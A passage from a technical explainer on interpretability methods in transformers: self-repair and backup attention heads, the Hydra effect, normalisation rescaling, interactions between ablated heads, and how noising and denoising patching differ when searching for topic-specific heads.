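Each name mover contributes 0.84 to the margin on average, but removing one lowers the margin by only about 0.10. Removing either group of heads also has little effect while the other is intact. Removing both groups does almost twice the damage predicted by adding up the single-head results, whereas for a random set of the same size, the damage roughly matches that sum. With both groups removed, the model still has a margin of about 1.27 and an accuracy of 71.4%, so these eleven heads are not its only way of finding the name.

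Because a larger direct contribution does not prove that the backups keep the answer right, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond. The margin fell by 0.57 more than when the backups could respond. The backups' response also grew gradually as more name movers were removed. Removing a backup head lowered the margin by an average of 0.046 with all name movers in place, and by 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102 with one, two and three removed. For random heads, the drop stayed near 0.01.

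The list of eight is incomplete, and the heads on it differ. In a separate analysis, Gong and colleagues looked for weak heads that attend to the right name and copy it, without removing anything first. They found five, only three of which were on the original list. The original eight lie in layers 9 to 11. A head in layer 9 computes its output before any name mover has written to the residual stream, so removing the name movers can't change that output, although it can still change the output's effect on the logits through normalisation.

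### Measuring self-repair

Researchers call this kind of recovery *self-repair*. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define its size by comparing a head's direct effect with its total effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right answer's logit after the head's output is replaced, and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution to that logit. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, and replacing its output with something uninformative lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

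The same calculation works for a margin and for several heads together. In the IOI experiment, the name movers' direct contribution fell by 2.52 logits and the margin fell by 0.28, so the self-repair was 2.24 logits, or 89% of the lost direct contribution.

The result can also be negative. If a helpful head's direct effect is 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by 0.8, the other 0.3 comes from later components contributing less to the logit. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage. The equation gives only the net effect of repair and breakage, so a value near zero could mean that later components didn't respond or that the two cancelled out.

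### The Hydra effect

Self-repair also occurs when a model recalls facts, which is closer to topic knowledge than the IOI task is. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's importance for the model's top answer in two ways:

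- For the direct effect, they computed how much the layer's output adds to the answer's logit.
- For the total effect, they replaced the layer's output at the last token with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and measured the change in the logit.

The total effect was smaller than the direct effect on most prompts and in most layers. This is unexpected, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output, which should make the total effect at least as large. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers, so a ranking by one would not reproduce a ranking by the other.

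To find out why, McGrath and colleagues removed one layer at a time and recomputed the direct effect of every later layer. In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention output of layer 20 much more important. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Most other attention layers barely changed. Several later MLPs, which had been lowering the answer's logit, lowered it less.

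Self-repair can evidently occur without dropout, since the model had been trained without it. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. It would be an obvious reason for a model to develop backups, because it forces the model to work with parts missing.

The name slightly exaggerates the finding, since McGrath and colleagues note that the repair is only partial on average. They also describe the examples of single layers as largely anecdotal. Because they removed whole attention layers, the experiment can't show whether one head took over from another, or whether the heads involved were specific to sports.

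### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads on ordinary text instead of selected prompts. They ran Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on a million tokens from its training data. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared the head's direct effect with the resulting change in the next token's logit. They then repeated the measurement in other models, focusing on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect.

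Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, across several model families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete, so removing a head still caused a small loss. It also varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. At least one head in Pythia-410M had a significant direct effect that was not clearly related to the damage from removing it.

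This variation is a particular problem for topic tests because repair may differ between topics. Suppose a head contributes 1.0 to the margin on both medical and music questions. If later components repair 0.2 of the loss on medicine and 0.8 on music, the measured damage is 0.8 on medicine and 0.2 on music. The head then has a specificity score of 0.6 and looks medical, although it contributes equally to both topics. Repair can therefore make a general head look topic-specific or hide a head that really is, and matching the prompts for format and difficulty would not necessarily prevent either error.

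### Where the repair comes from

At least four processes can make a head's total effect smaller than its direct effect. Only some of them cause the replacement test to understate the head's actual contribution.

If a backup head supplies what the replaced head used to supply, the test understates what the replaced head does in the intact model.

Without the name movers, the copy-suppressing head lowers the correct name's logit by less. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this reduced copy suppression accounts for 39% of the self-repair on the IOI task.

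Self-repair can also occur because some later MLPs erase part of what earlier components have written. Rushing and Nanda give an example in which an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one subtracts $0.7x$ in response. Removing the early component also removes this subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ and the equation gives $0.7x$ of self-repair.

They traced this repair to small groups of neurons within the MLPs. In Llama-7B, where each MLP has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases where the head contributed most. But the neurons differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so disabling the same few neurons every time would not prevent it.

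The word "repair" is misleading for copy suppression and erasure. In the example above, the early component never added more than $0.3x$ to the final answer, because the model always cancelled the rest. The small damage from removing the component accurately measures its net contribution, which the direct effect overstates. A low total effect is misleading when a backup takes over, but informative when a later component stops cancelling the removed component's output.

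*Rescaling.* Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the residual stream usually shortens the final vector, so the model divides by a smaller number before computing the logits and every remaining contribution grows. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the replacement, Rushing and Nanda show that

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

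when nothing else downstream responds. As an invented example, take a right answer with a logit of 15 and a head that contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the loss. At 1.04 the logit would rise by 0.08, and a useful head would appear harmful.

How often the divisor shrinks depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor shrank in 90.7% of cases when Rushing and Nanda substituted an output from other text, 98.8% when they substituted an average, and 100% when they substituted zeros. They estimate that rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat this figure as a rough indication. Elsewhere in the paper, they give 30% as rescaling's share of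 the repair, which is a different quantity.

Measuring the margin reduces the problem because rescaling then multiplies a smaller number. If the head in the example contributes 0.5 to a margin of 3, the same 2% change leaves a loss of 0.45 instead of 0.21. When Gong and colleagues held the divisors at their original values throughout GPT-2 small, the eight backups' effect on the output still grew by 81% as much, so rescaling accounted for only a minor part of the growth.

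### Why would a model have backups?

Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components work by improving a running guess, which they call the *iterative inference hypothesis*. An early part of the model marks a task as needed. The first head able to do the task does it, and its output marks the task as complete for later heads. If a researcher removes that head, the task stays marked as needed and a later head does it. On this account, several heads can do the same job but usually only the first one does, and the model has no special mechanism for coping with damage.

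Two observations about the name movers support the idea. The backups sometimes copy names on ordinary text with every head in place, so they do more than fill in for missing heads. They also start copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, Rushing and Nanda informally observed that induction heads do not seem to have backups. They suggest that some tasks may be so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them, while others may be too complex for several heads to each perform.

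It isn't clear which pattern would hold for heads that retrieve medical facts. The Hydra experiment makes self-repair in factual recall likely, but there one whole layer compensated for another, and the prompts covered many subjects.

### Redundancy without repair

A head can also seem dispensable even when no other component changes in response to its removal. Suppose an answer has a margin of 3, and ten heads each add 0.5 to it. Removing any one head lowers the margin to 2.5 and leaves the answer unchanged, but removing all ten lowers it to −2 and changes the answer.

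Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, report something similar in models that read both images and text. They showed the models objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. To answer "red", the model must use what it knows instead of what it sees. By exchanging activations between this question and one about the colour in the picture, they identified a small group of heads in each model that promote the remembered answer. They then set these heads' outputs to zero at the last token, using only examples the model had answered correctly.

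| Model | Heads in the group | Answers flipped by removing the group | Answers flipped by removing the leading head alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 | 84.9% | 41.1% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 | 68.4% | 9.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 95.9% | 58.7% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 | 88.7% | 18.1% |

In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that flipped when the whole group was removed could not be flipped by removing any one head. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was only 35.3%, and a single head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Removing one head at a time and counting changed answers would therefore have easily revealed the most important head in PaliGemma 3B, but might have revealed almost nothing in Qwen-VL 7B.

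Lietzow and colleagues conclude that redundancy depends on the architecture. Size may matter too, since in both families tested at two sizes, the leading head had much less influence in the larger model. But the larger models also had larger groups of heads, and two families are too few to establish a trend.

Lietzow and colleagues describe the surviving answers as "compensated", but they attribute the redundancy in Qwen-VL 7B to many heads each contributing a part rather than to dormant backups. Removing a single head still lowered the remembered answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so the heads were already contributing. Lietzow and colleagues did not compare these losses with the heads' direct effects, so some repair may also have occurred.

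Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-2 small's MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first left the model able to do the IOI task, but removing all of them made it fail. This too could be due to repair, to many small contributions, or to both.

### When a small change is enough

The vision-language results suggest that single-head tests can be useful despite redundancy. Other heads usually compensate only partly for a replaced head, so the margin may fall a little even when no answer changes. Researchers can detect that fall by measuring margins instead of accuracy.

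Rushing and Nanda add that finding a circuit requires only deciding which heads matter, not measuring how much each one does. A few heads tend to matter far more than the rest, so they may still rank at the top after losing much of their measured effect. For example, if one head truly contributes 3.0 and every other head contributes less than 0.2, repairing 80% of the first head's loss still leaves it well ahead at 0.6.

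This argument works best when the important heads stand out by a wide margin and repair affects them all to a similar degree. It is weaker for borderline heads. If a head contributes 1.0 and 90% of its loss is repaired, removing it causes damage of 0.1, so it ranks below a head that contributes 0.3 and has none of its loss repaired. In the IOI experiment, removing one name mover caused average damage of about 0.10, compared with 0.046 for a backup. That gap is far smaller than the gap between their average direct contributions, which are 0.84 for name movers and 0.07 for backups.

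Partial repair also increases the number of prompts needed to detect a head's effect. Suppose the damage from removing a head varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the researcher applies a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 heads. A head with an average damage of 0.84 would typically pass with fewer than ten prompts, but one with an average damage of 0.10 would need about 380. An experiment with 100 prompts would probably miss the second head, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that it does nothing.

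If a head has a large direct effect but little total effect, either a backup takes over when it is removed or later components normally cancel what it writes. To help tell these apart, one can remove the head while holding later heads at their original outputs, as in the test of the IOI backups. If the margin falls much further than it does when the later heads can respond, their response had been making up for the loss. They could have done this by adding new support or by reducing their suppression, so one also needs to check whether they were lowering the margin before the removal.

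### A backup that leaves no trace

None of this helps if the backup is completely inactive until the first head is gone. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small model. Its logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \bigl[q + (1-q)\,a\bigr]\,w$$

where $w$ is the change in the logits that produces the right answer. The value $q$ is 1 when the primary head is present and 0 when it is removed, and $a$ is the same for the backup. The term in brackets gives the share of $w$ that reaches the output:

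| Primary head | Backup head | Share of $w$ in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 1 |
| Present | Removed | 1 |
| Removed | Present | 1 |
| Removed | Removed | 0 |

Removing either head alone changes no logits. Using the margin instead of accuracy or adding prompts doesn't help, because there is no effect to detect. The primary head can still be found from its direct effect, but the backup has no direct effect while the primary is present.

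The proof also adds a third head that has the same activation as the backup but is connected to nothing. In the intact model, removing either head alone has the same effect, and the two heads have the same gradient (the effect of very small changes to a head's output). Any score calculated only from a head's activation, single-removal effect, and gradient is therefore the same for both.

The real backups in GPT-2 small together contribute 0.57 to the margin before anything is removed, and removing them one at a time does a little damage. Even so, when Gong and colleagues ranked the other 141 heads by how much removing each one changed the output, none of the eight backups was in the top 20. A search that removes one head at a time can therefore miss backups even when they are already partly active.

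Backup heads can sometimes be identified by what they attend to, without removing anything from the model. In the IOI task, the eight backups give the right name 19% of their attention on average, compared with 3% for other heads. This is easy to check because the answer is a word in the prompt. A backup for medical knowledge might attend to the name of a disease, but so might heads that copy words, track grammar or carry information about the disease that the question doesn't ask for. Its attention alone would not show that it could supply the answer if another head failed.

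## How the effects of several heads combine

Backup heads are only one way the effect of removing a head can depend on other heads. When one head relies on another, removing either may do as much damage as removing both. Researchers can't distinguish these relationships by testing heads one at a time, so they need to measure the damage from removing sets of heads together.

### Damage for a set of heads

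Let $Y(S)$ be the average margin after a researcher replaces every head in the set $S$, so that $Y(\varnothing)$ is the margin of the intact model. The damage is

$$D(S) = Y(\varnothing) - Y(S)$$

and the interaction between two heads is the damage from replacing both, minus the damage from replacing each alone:

$$I(A,B) = D(A,B) - D(A) - D(B)$$

This is also the amount by which the damage from removing $A$ grows once $B$ is gone. Suppose the output is 1 with both heads in place and 0 with both removed. Three simple cases are possible:

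| Case | Damage from $A$ alone | Damage from $B$ alone | Damage from both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head suffices | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| The model needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| The heads add | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

If either of two heads is enough on its own, removing one at a time does no damage, so neither appears to matter. If the model needs both, removing either one causes the full loss of 1, so the two single-head losses add up to 2, even though removing both heads together would also cause a loss of only 1.

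With three heads, one subtracts everything that the single heads and pairs already explain:

$$I(A,B,C) = D(A,B,C) - D(A,B) - D(A,C) - D(B,C) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C)$$

The general rule, known as inclusion and exclusion, alternates signs in the same way for a set $T$ of any size:

$$I(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, D(R)$$

For a single head, $I$ is the damage from patching that head. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the damage from patching any set of heads is exactly the sum of $I$ over all the set's non-empty subsets.

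Removing heads in pairs is not always enough to show their effect. If any one of three heads suffices, removing one or two of them causes a damage of 0, and only removing all three reveals that they matter. The triple term is then +1. It is also +1 if all three are necessary, because each single damage is 1 and each pair interaction is −1. The sign of a triple term therefore means little without the pair interactions.

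The number of terms grows very quickly with the number of heads. The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small have 4,095 non-empty subsets. The model's 144 heads have 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about $2.2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets in total. At one second per test, the pairs would take about three hours and the triples nearly six days, but testing every subset is impossible.

Interactions also affect the search for topic-specific heads. Extending the specificity score to a pair gives

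$$S_{AB} = S_A + S_B + I_{\text{topic}}(A,B) - I_{\text{control}}(A,B)$$

Suppose either of two heads can supply the model's medical facts, and neither affects its output on music. Each head has a specificity of 0 when tested alone, but the pair has a specificity of 1. A search that first discards every head with a low individual score would miss both.

### Sharing out the credit

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, is a way to divide the joint damage among the heads. Imagine removing the heads one at a time in a random order and recording how much damage each adds when its turn comes. A head's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders. For two heads, that is the average of the damage when $A$ goes first and when it goes last:

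$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,D(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[D(A,B) - D(B)\bigr]$$

| Case | Damage when $A$ goes first | Damage when $A$ goes last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either head suffices | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The model needs both | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The heads add | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The values always add up to the joint damage, which makes them a fair way to divide credit among the heads. But they are identical in all three cases, so one needs the interaction to tell whether removing one head would cause none, some or all of that damage.

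For larger sets, the Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its members:

$$\phi_h = \sum_{T \ni h} \frac{I(T)}{|T|}$$

Computing it exactly requires measuring every subset of heads. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) avoids this by keeping only the terms for single heads and pairs, although the quantity it divides among the heads describes attention patterns, not damage. The shortcut can fail badly when applied to damage. In both three-head examples above, it gives every head zero, while the true value is a third for each.

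### Where interactions come from

The damage from removing several heads together is not the sum of the damage from removing each one alone, even though heads add their outputs to the residual stream. The main reason is that later heads take earlier heads' outputs as part of their input. If a later head needs an earlier head's output to work, removing the earlier one disables both, and removing the later one as well does little further damage. The interaction is then negative, meaning that the combined damage is less than the sum of the separate damages.

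Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used the weights to estimate which heads could communicate in this way. If $W$ is the matrix through which an earlier head writes and $R$ a matrix through which a later head reads, their coupling is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\,\lVert W \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For randomly oriented matrices, $C^2$ averages $1/d$, where $d$ is the length of the residual stream vector (768 in GPT-2 small). When Wang examined how earlier heads could influence later heads' keys in that model, 55% of pairs were at least two standard deviations above chance and 34% at least two below. Head 11 in layer 4, which attends to the previous token, had the strongest coupling of this kind with every one of the five induction heads. Most pairs of heads are thus far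 from independent, but the weights show only which heads could communicate, not which ones do on a medical question.

Normalisation can create an interaction between heads that don't affect each other's outputs. Suppose the final vector has a part of length 3 that affects no logit, and two heads each add 2 in the direction that favours the right answer. The model divides by the vector's length, and the margin is 10 times the result. With both heads, the length is 5 and the margin is 8. With one head, the length is about 3.61 and the margin is 5.55, and with neither, the margin is 0. Removing one head therefore lowers the margin by 2.45, while removing both lowers it by 8. The interaction is +3.1, the amount by which the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. If the researcher holds the divisor at 5, removing each head lowers the margin by 4 and the interaction disappears.

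The output measure can also create interactions by saturating. Suppose there are two possible answers and two heads each add 3 to the margin. Measured by the margin, the heads simply add. Measured by the probability of the right answer, they interact, and the sign depends on how well the model would do without them:

| Margin without either head | Probability with both | Probability with one | Probability with neither | Interaction |
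|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 0.953 | 0.500 | +0.41 |
| −6 | 0.500 | 0.047 | 0.002 | −0.41 |

Either head is nearly enough for the easier question, while the harder one requires both, even though the heads do exactly the same thing in each case. So if the medical questions are easier than the controls, a difference in how the heads interact may reflect only the difference in difficulty. Saturation can also occur inside the model, where measuring the margin doesn't help. Attention weights are computed from scores with the same kind of formula as output probabilities, so two heads that both direct a later head towards the name of a disease can saturate its attention.

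KL divergence has a different problem. For small logit changes, it is roughly half the variance of the changes, weighted by the model's probabilities. If removing two heads changes the logits by $u_A$ and $u_B$, and these changes simply add, then

$$D_{KL}(A,B) \approx D_{KL}(A) + D_{KL}(B) + \mathrm{Cov}(u_A, u_B)$$

If two heads have identical effects on the logits, their joint divergence is twice the sum of their separate divergences. If their effects are equal and opposite, the joint divergence is close to zero. Both results can occur even if the heads don't influence each other.

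### Why "redundancy" can have either sign

This matters for the head pairs that Jain and colleagues removed in their study of sycophancy, because they measured the effects by KL divergence. Four of their six pairs show the range of results:

| Pair (layer and head) | Sum of separate divergences | Joint divergence | Ratio | Their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 | Synergistic |
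| 26.6 and 22.9 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 1.51 | Synergistic |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 | Strongly redundant |
| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.16 | Strongly redundant |

The ratios don't establish either synergy or redundancy. Jain and colleagues describe the redundant heads as backups that can substitute for one another, but removing two such heads should do more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. A ratio below 0.5 also means that removing both heads disturbed the output less than removing one of them alone, so the second removal must have undone part of the first one's effect. Heads that push the logits in opposite directions would produce this result. A ratio of 1.74 is possible for two heads that push the logits in similar directions and whose effects simply add.

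Jain and colleagues' results for larger groups were no more consistent. Removing the top six heads together produced between 17% and 24% of the summed divergence, depending on the kind of sycophancy, while removing the top ten produced between 96% and 148%. Removed heads can't compensate for anything, which contradicts their claim that the six compensate for each other when all are removed.

Part of the confusion over signs comes from the difference between adding heads and removing them. Suppose a researcher starts with neither head and adds them back. If either suffices, the first restores the whole output and the second adds nothing, so the two together contribute less than the sum of their separate contributions. Counted this way, the interaction is −1, and "redundancy" is a natural name for a negative value. Counted as damage, the same pair has an interaction of +1. The following table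 uses damage throughout:

| Mechanism | Sign of the interaction |
|---|---|
| One head takes over when the other is gone | Positive |
| The output or a later component saturates when both heads are present | Positive |
| A later head depends on an earlier one, and both help | Negative |
| The output crosses a threshold only with both heads present | Negative |
| KL divergence, with logit changes in similar directions | Positive |
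| KL divergence, with logit changes in opposing directions | Negative |

Some papers use "redundancy" to describe overlap between heads rather than the effects of damaging them. Bouchaffra recorded where each head in a layer attended most strongly on 500 mathematics problems and calculated how much information the heads shared. The terms for groups of three heads were all negative, which Bouchaffra interprets as redundancy among the three. However, almost every pair in BERT's first layer shared about 6.215 units of information, which is the natural logarithm of 500. Pairs would share this amount if every problem produced a unique pattern in every head, even if the heads were unrelated. The result may therefore reflect the small sample more than the model.

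Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measured how strongly each head responded over 100 generated tokens. They call two heads redundant if each carries the same information over time, and synergistic if some information is available only from both together. The synergistic heads were mostly in the middle layers. Removing heads in order from most to least synergistic changed the models' outputs more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the weights of the most redundant heads lowered mathematics scores the least.

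That result could mean that the redundant heads back each other up, that they matter little, or that middle layers matter more than early and late ones. To decide between these explanations, one would have to compare the joint damage with the single-head damages within the same layers.

### What noising and denoising each measure

A head can also interact with the rest of the model as a whole. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use this to explain why noising and denoising disagree. Let $h$ be the head's output on the clean prompt and $r$ everything else that reaches the residual stream at that point, including the outputs of other heads in the same layer. Let $h'$ and $r'$ be the same quantities on the corrupted prompt. If $\Phi(r,h)$ is the resulting margin, the two methods measure

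$$\text{noising} = \Phi(r,h) - \Phi(r,h')$$

$$\text{denoising} = \Phi(r',h) - \Phi(r',h')$$

The only difference is whether the rest of the model processes the clean prompt ($r$) or the corrupted one ($r'$). Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect gives

$$\text{INT} = \Phi(r,h) - \Phi(r,h') - \Phi(r',h) + \Phi(r',h')$$

so the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus INT. In the language of causal mediation analysis, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues borrow from statistics, denoising measures the *pure indirect effect*, and noising measures this effect plus an interaction term. INT is positive when the head has a larger effect in its normal surroundings. Because it is defined on outputs instead of damage, its sign is the reverse of $I$ for the same pair.

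The three simple cases show what each method can find. Here, "the rest" is the second head:

| Case | Noising one head | Denoising one head | INT | Name as a logic gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head suffices | 0 | 1 | −1 | OR |
| The model needs both | 1 | 0 | +1 | AND |
| The heads add | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | ADDER |

The gate names come from *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), which analyses connections between components. It proves that noising recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, that denoising does the reverse, and that both recover complete ADDER gates. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses this result to distinguish the three gates by running both kinds of search and comparing the resulting circuits. A connection that appears only with noising belongs to an AND gate, one that appears only with denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one that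 appears with both belongs to an ADDER gate.

The analysis also shows that a circuit can reproduce a model's answers and still be incomplete. The smallest set of connections that matches the output as closely as possible includes every connection from the AND and ADDER gates, but only one from each OR gate. If two heads could each supply the same medical fact, a search for the smallest circuit would keep one and discard the other.

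### When the two methods agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a limit on how large INT can be. Let $\delta_M = h - h'$ be the change in the head's output, $\delta_B = r - r'$ the change in everything else, and $\Psi(z)$ the margin as a function of the residual stream $z$. Start from the fully corrupted stream $z'$ and restore a fraction $s$ of the head's change and a fraction $t$ of the rest:

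$$g(s,t) = \Psi(z' + s\,\delta_M + t\,\delta_B)$$

Then INT is $g(1,1) - g(0,1) - g(1,0) + g(0,0)$, the difference between the head's effect at $t=1$ and at $t=0$. One can write that difference as an integral over both fractions:

$$\text{INT} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \delta_M^{\top}\, \nabla^2\Psi(z)\, \delta_B \; ds\, dt$$

where $z$ is the stream at each $s$ and $t$, and $\nabla^2\Psi$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how curved the function is. It follows that

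$$|\text{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\max_z \lVert\nabla^2\Psi(z)\rVert$$

with the maximum taken over the streams between the clean and corrupted ones. INT can be large only if the head's output changes a lot, the rest of the stream changes a lot, and the later layers respond in a curved way. If the later layers acted as a straight-line function, noising and denoising would always agree.

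Tests on real models broadly fit this account. The next table gives the rank correlation between the average noising and denoising effects of all heads, where 1 means that both methods rank the heads identically:

| Task | Change in the corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | A word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
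| Greater-than | The last two digits of a year become 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | New, unrelated names replace all the names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | New, unrelated names replace all the names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | The last two digits of a year become 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the greater-than task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the methods to less similar prompts. The IOI results in GPT-2 small support this, since only the corruption differs between those results. But the greater-than prompts differ in only two digits, so counting the changed words is a poor way to predict whether the methods will agree.

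Using very similar prompts reduces INT, but it can also hide important heads. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, none of the IOI circuit's four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising. One of them ranks second when the corrupted prompt uses new names.

Success on artificial test models can be falsely reassuring. Of 129 transformers compiled from known programs with Tracr, 99 had essentially zero INT everywhere, so a search method could do well on them without handling interactions.

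### How the disagreement differs between heads

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small shows how much the choice of method matters for individual heads. These are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts, in logits, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets:

| Layer and head | Role | Denoising | Noising | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Copies the right name | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Copies the right name | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
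| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | +1.06 |
| 8.6 | Steers later heads away from the wrong name | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | +1.24 |
| 10.7 | Suppresses the name it attends to | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | +0.37 |

Head 9.6 ranks as the second most helpful head under denoising but the third most harmful under noising. Restoring its clean output in a corrupted run inserts the right name directly, whereas removing that output from a clean run lets other components compensate. The opposite happens with heads 5.5 and 8.6, which influence where later heads attend. The corrupted prompt no longer contains the right name, so directing attention within it can't recover the name.

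The same pattern might help classify medical heads. A head that delivers a medical fact that other heads could also deliver should have a large denoising effect and a small noising effect. A head that only passes on to later heads the information that the text is medical should show the reverse. These predictions are based on the name task, and the averages may hide a lot of variation. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than the average effect.

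INT also doesn't identify which other heads are responsible. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers have a negative INT, but their interaction with the name movers as a group is at most 0.02 logits in size.

To find the partners, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured $I$ for each pairing of the four S-inhibition heads, which include 8.6, with the nine earlier heads that detect the repeated name. All 36 interactions were negative, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. This fits a chain in which the S-inhibition heads depend on the earlier heads' output.

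The S-inhibition heads also interact with the two heads that suppress names, and all eight of those interactions were positive. The largest was +0.63, between heads 8.6 and 10.7. Head 10.7 normally lowers the margin by 1.25, but removing 8.6 halves this to 0.62. The interaction therefore comes from 10.7 depending on 8.6, not from one head backing up the other. Such a dependency makes the interaction negative when both heads are helpful, but positive here because 10.7 is harmful. The logic gates don't cover this case because they are based on the assumption that every component helps.

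### Removing whole groups

With larger groups, removing more heads can do less damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit with their outputs on the corrupted prompts, which lowered the margin by 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in the same way lowered it by only 3.68. The larger removal did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts, so a few extreme cases don't explain the result.

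Treating the circuit and the other 118 heads as two units gives the following damages:

| Heads replaced | Damage |
|---|---|
| 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| 118 outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |
| Interaction between the two groups | −2.52 |

The other heads raise the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is removed. Whether these heads help or harm therefore depends on which other heads are present, so adding up their single-head scores can't predict the effect of removing a large group.

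Vaidyanathan and colleagues again found both positive and negative interactions, this time among the early MLPs that GPT-2 small uses for the greater-than task. Earlier work had described these MLPs mainly as a chain, which would make their interactions negative. The first MLP does interact negatively with each of the next three, but the second and third interact positively. Removing them separately lowers the margin by 0.374 and 0.517, and removing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. The functions of these two MLPs seem to overlap, which the single removals would not have shown. The signs of the interactions were the same whether the MLPs' outputs were replaced with an average or with outputs from another prompt.

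Wang used the couplings between attention heads to divide the heads of GPT-2 small into communities, one of which contained 30 heads, including all five induction heads. Wang then gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them, and measured how much lower its loss was on the copy. Replacing the 30 heads' outputs with averages from ordinary text removed 94.7% of this advantage. Doing the same to five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%, and replacing the outputs of only the five induction heads removed 60.8%.

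The other 25 heads therefore account for a further 33.9 points once the induction heads are gone. Wang describes them as nearly inert individually and concludes that they contain redundant copying machinery. However, heads that each contributed about 1.4 points would also seem nearly inert, and the effects of 25 of them could add up to the same total. Removing the 25 while leaving the five induction heads in place would help to settle the question. Damage of about 34 points would mean that the two groups' effects add, and damage close to zero would support Wang's conclusion. Damage well above 34 points would suggest that the induction heads depend on the other 25.

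## Finding a set of heads, and whether the set is unique

Because heads interact, researchers have to search for a set of heads that carries medical knowledge, and there are far too many sets to test. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which can form about 9.3 trillion sets of five. At one second per test, trying them all would take nearly 300,000 years, and five may not be the right number. Every practical search tests a tiny fraction of the sets and relies on an assumption about how heads combine to rule out the rest.

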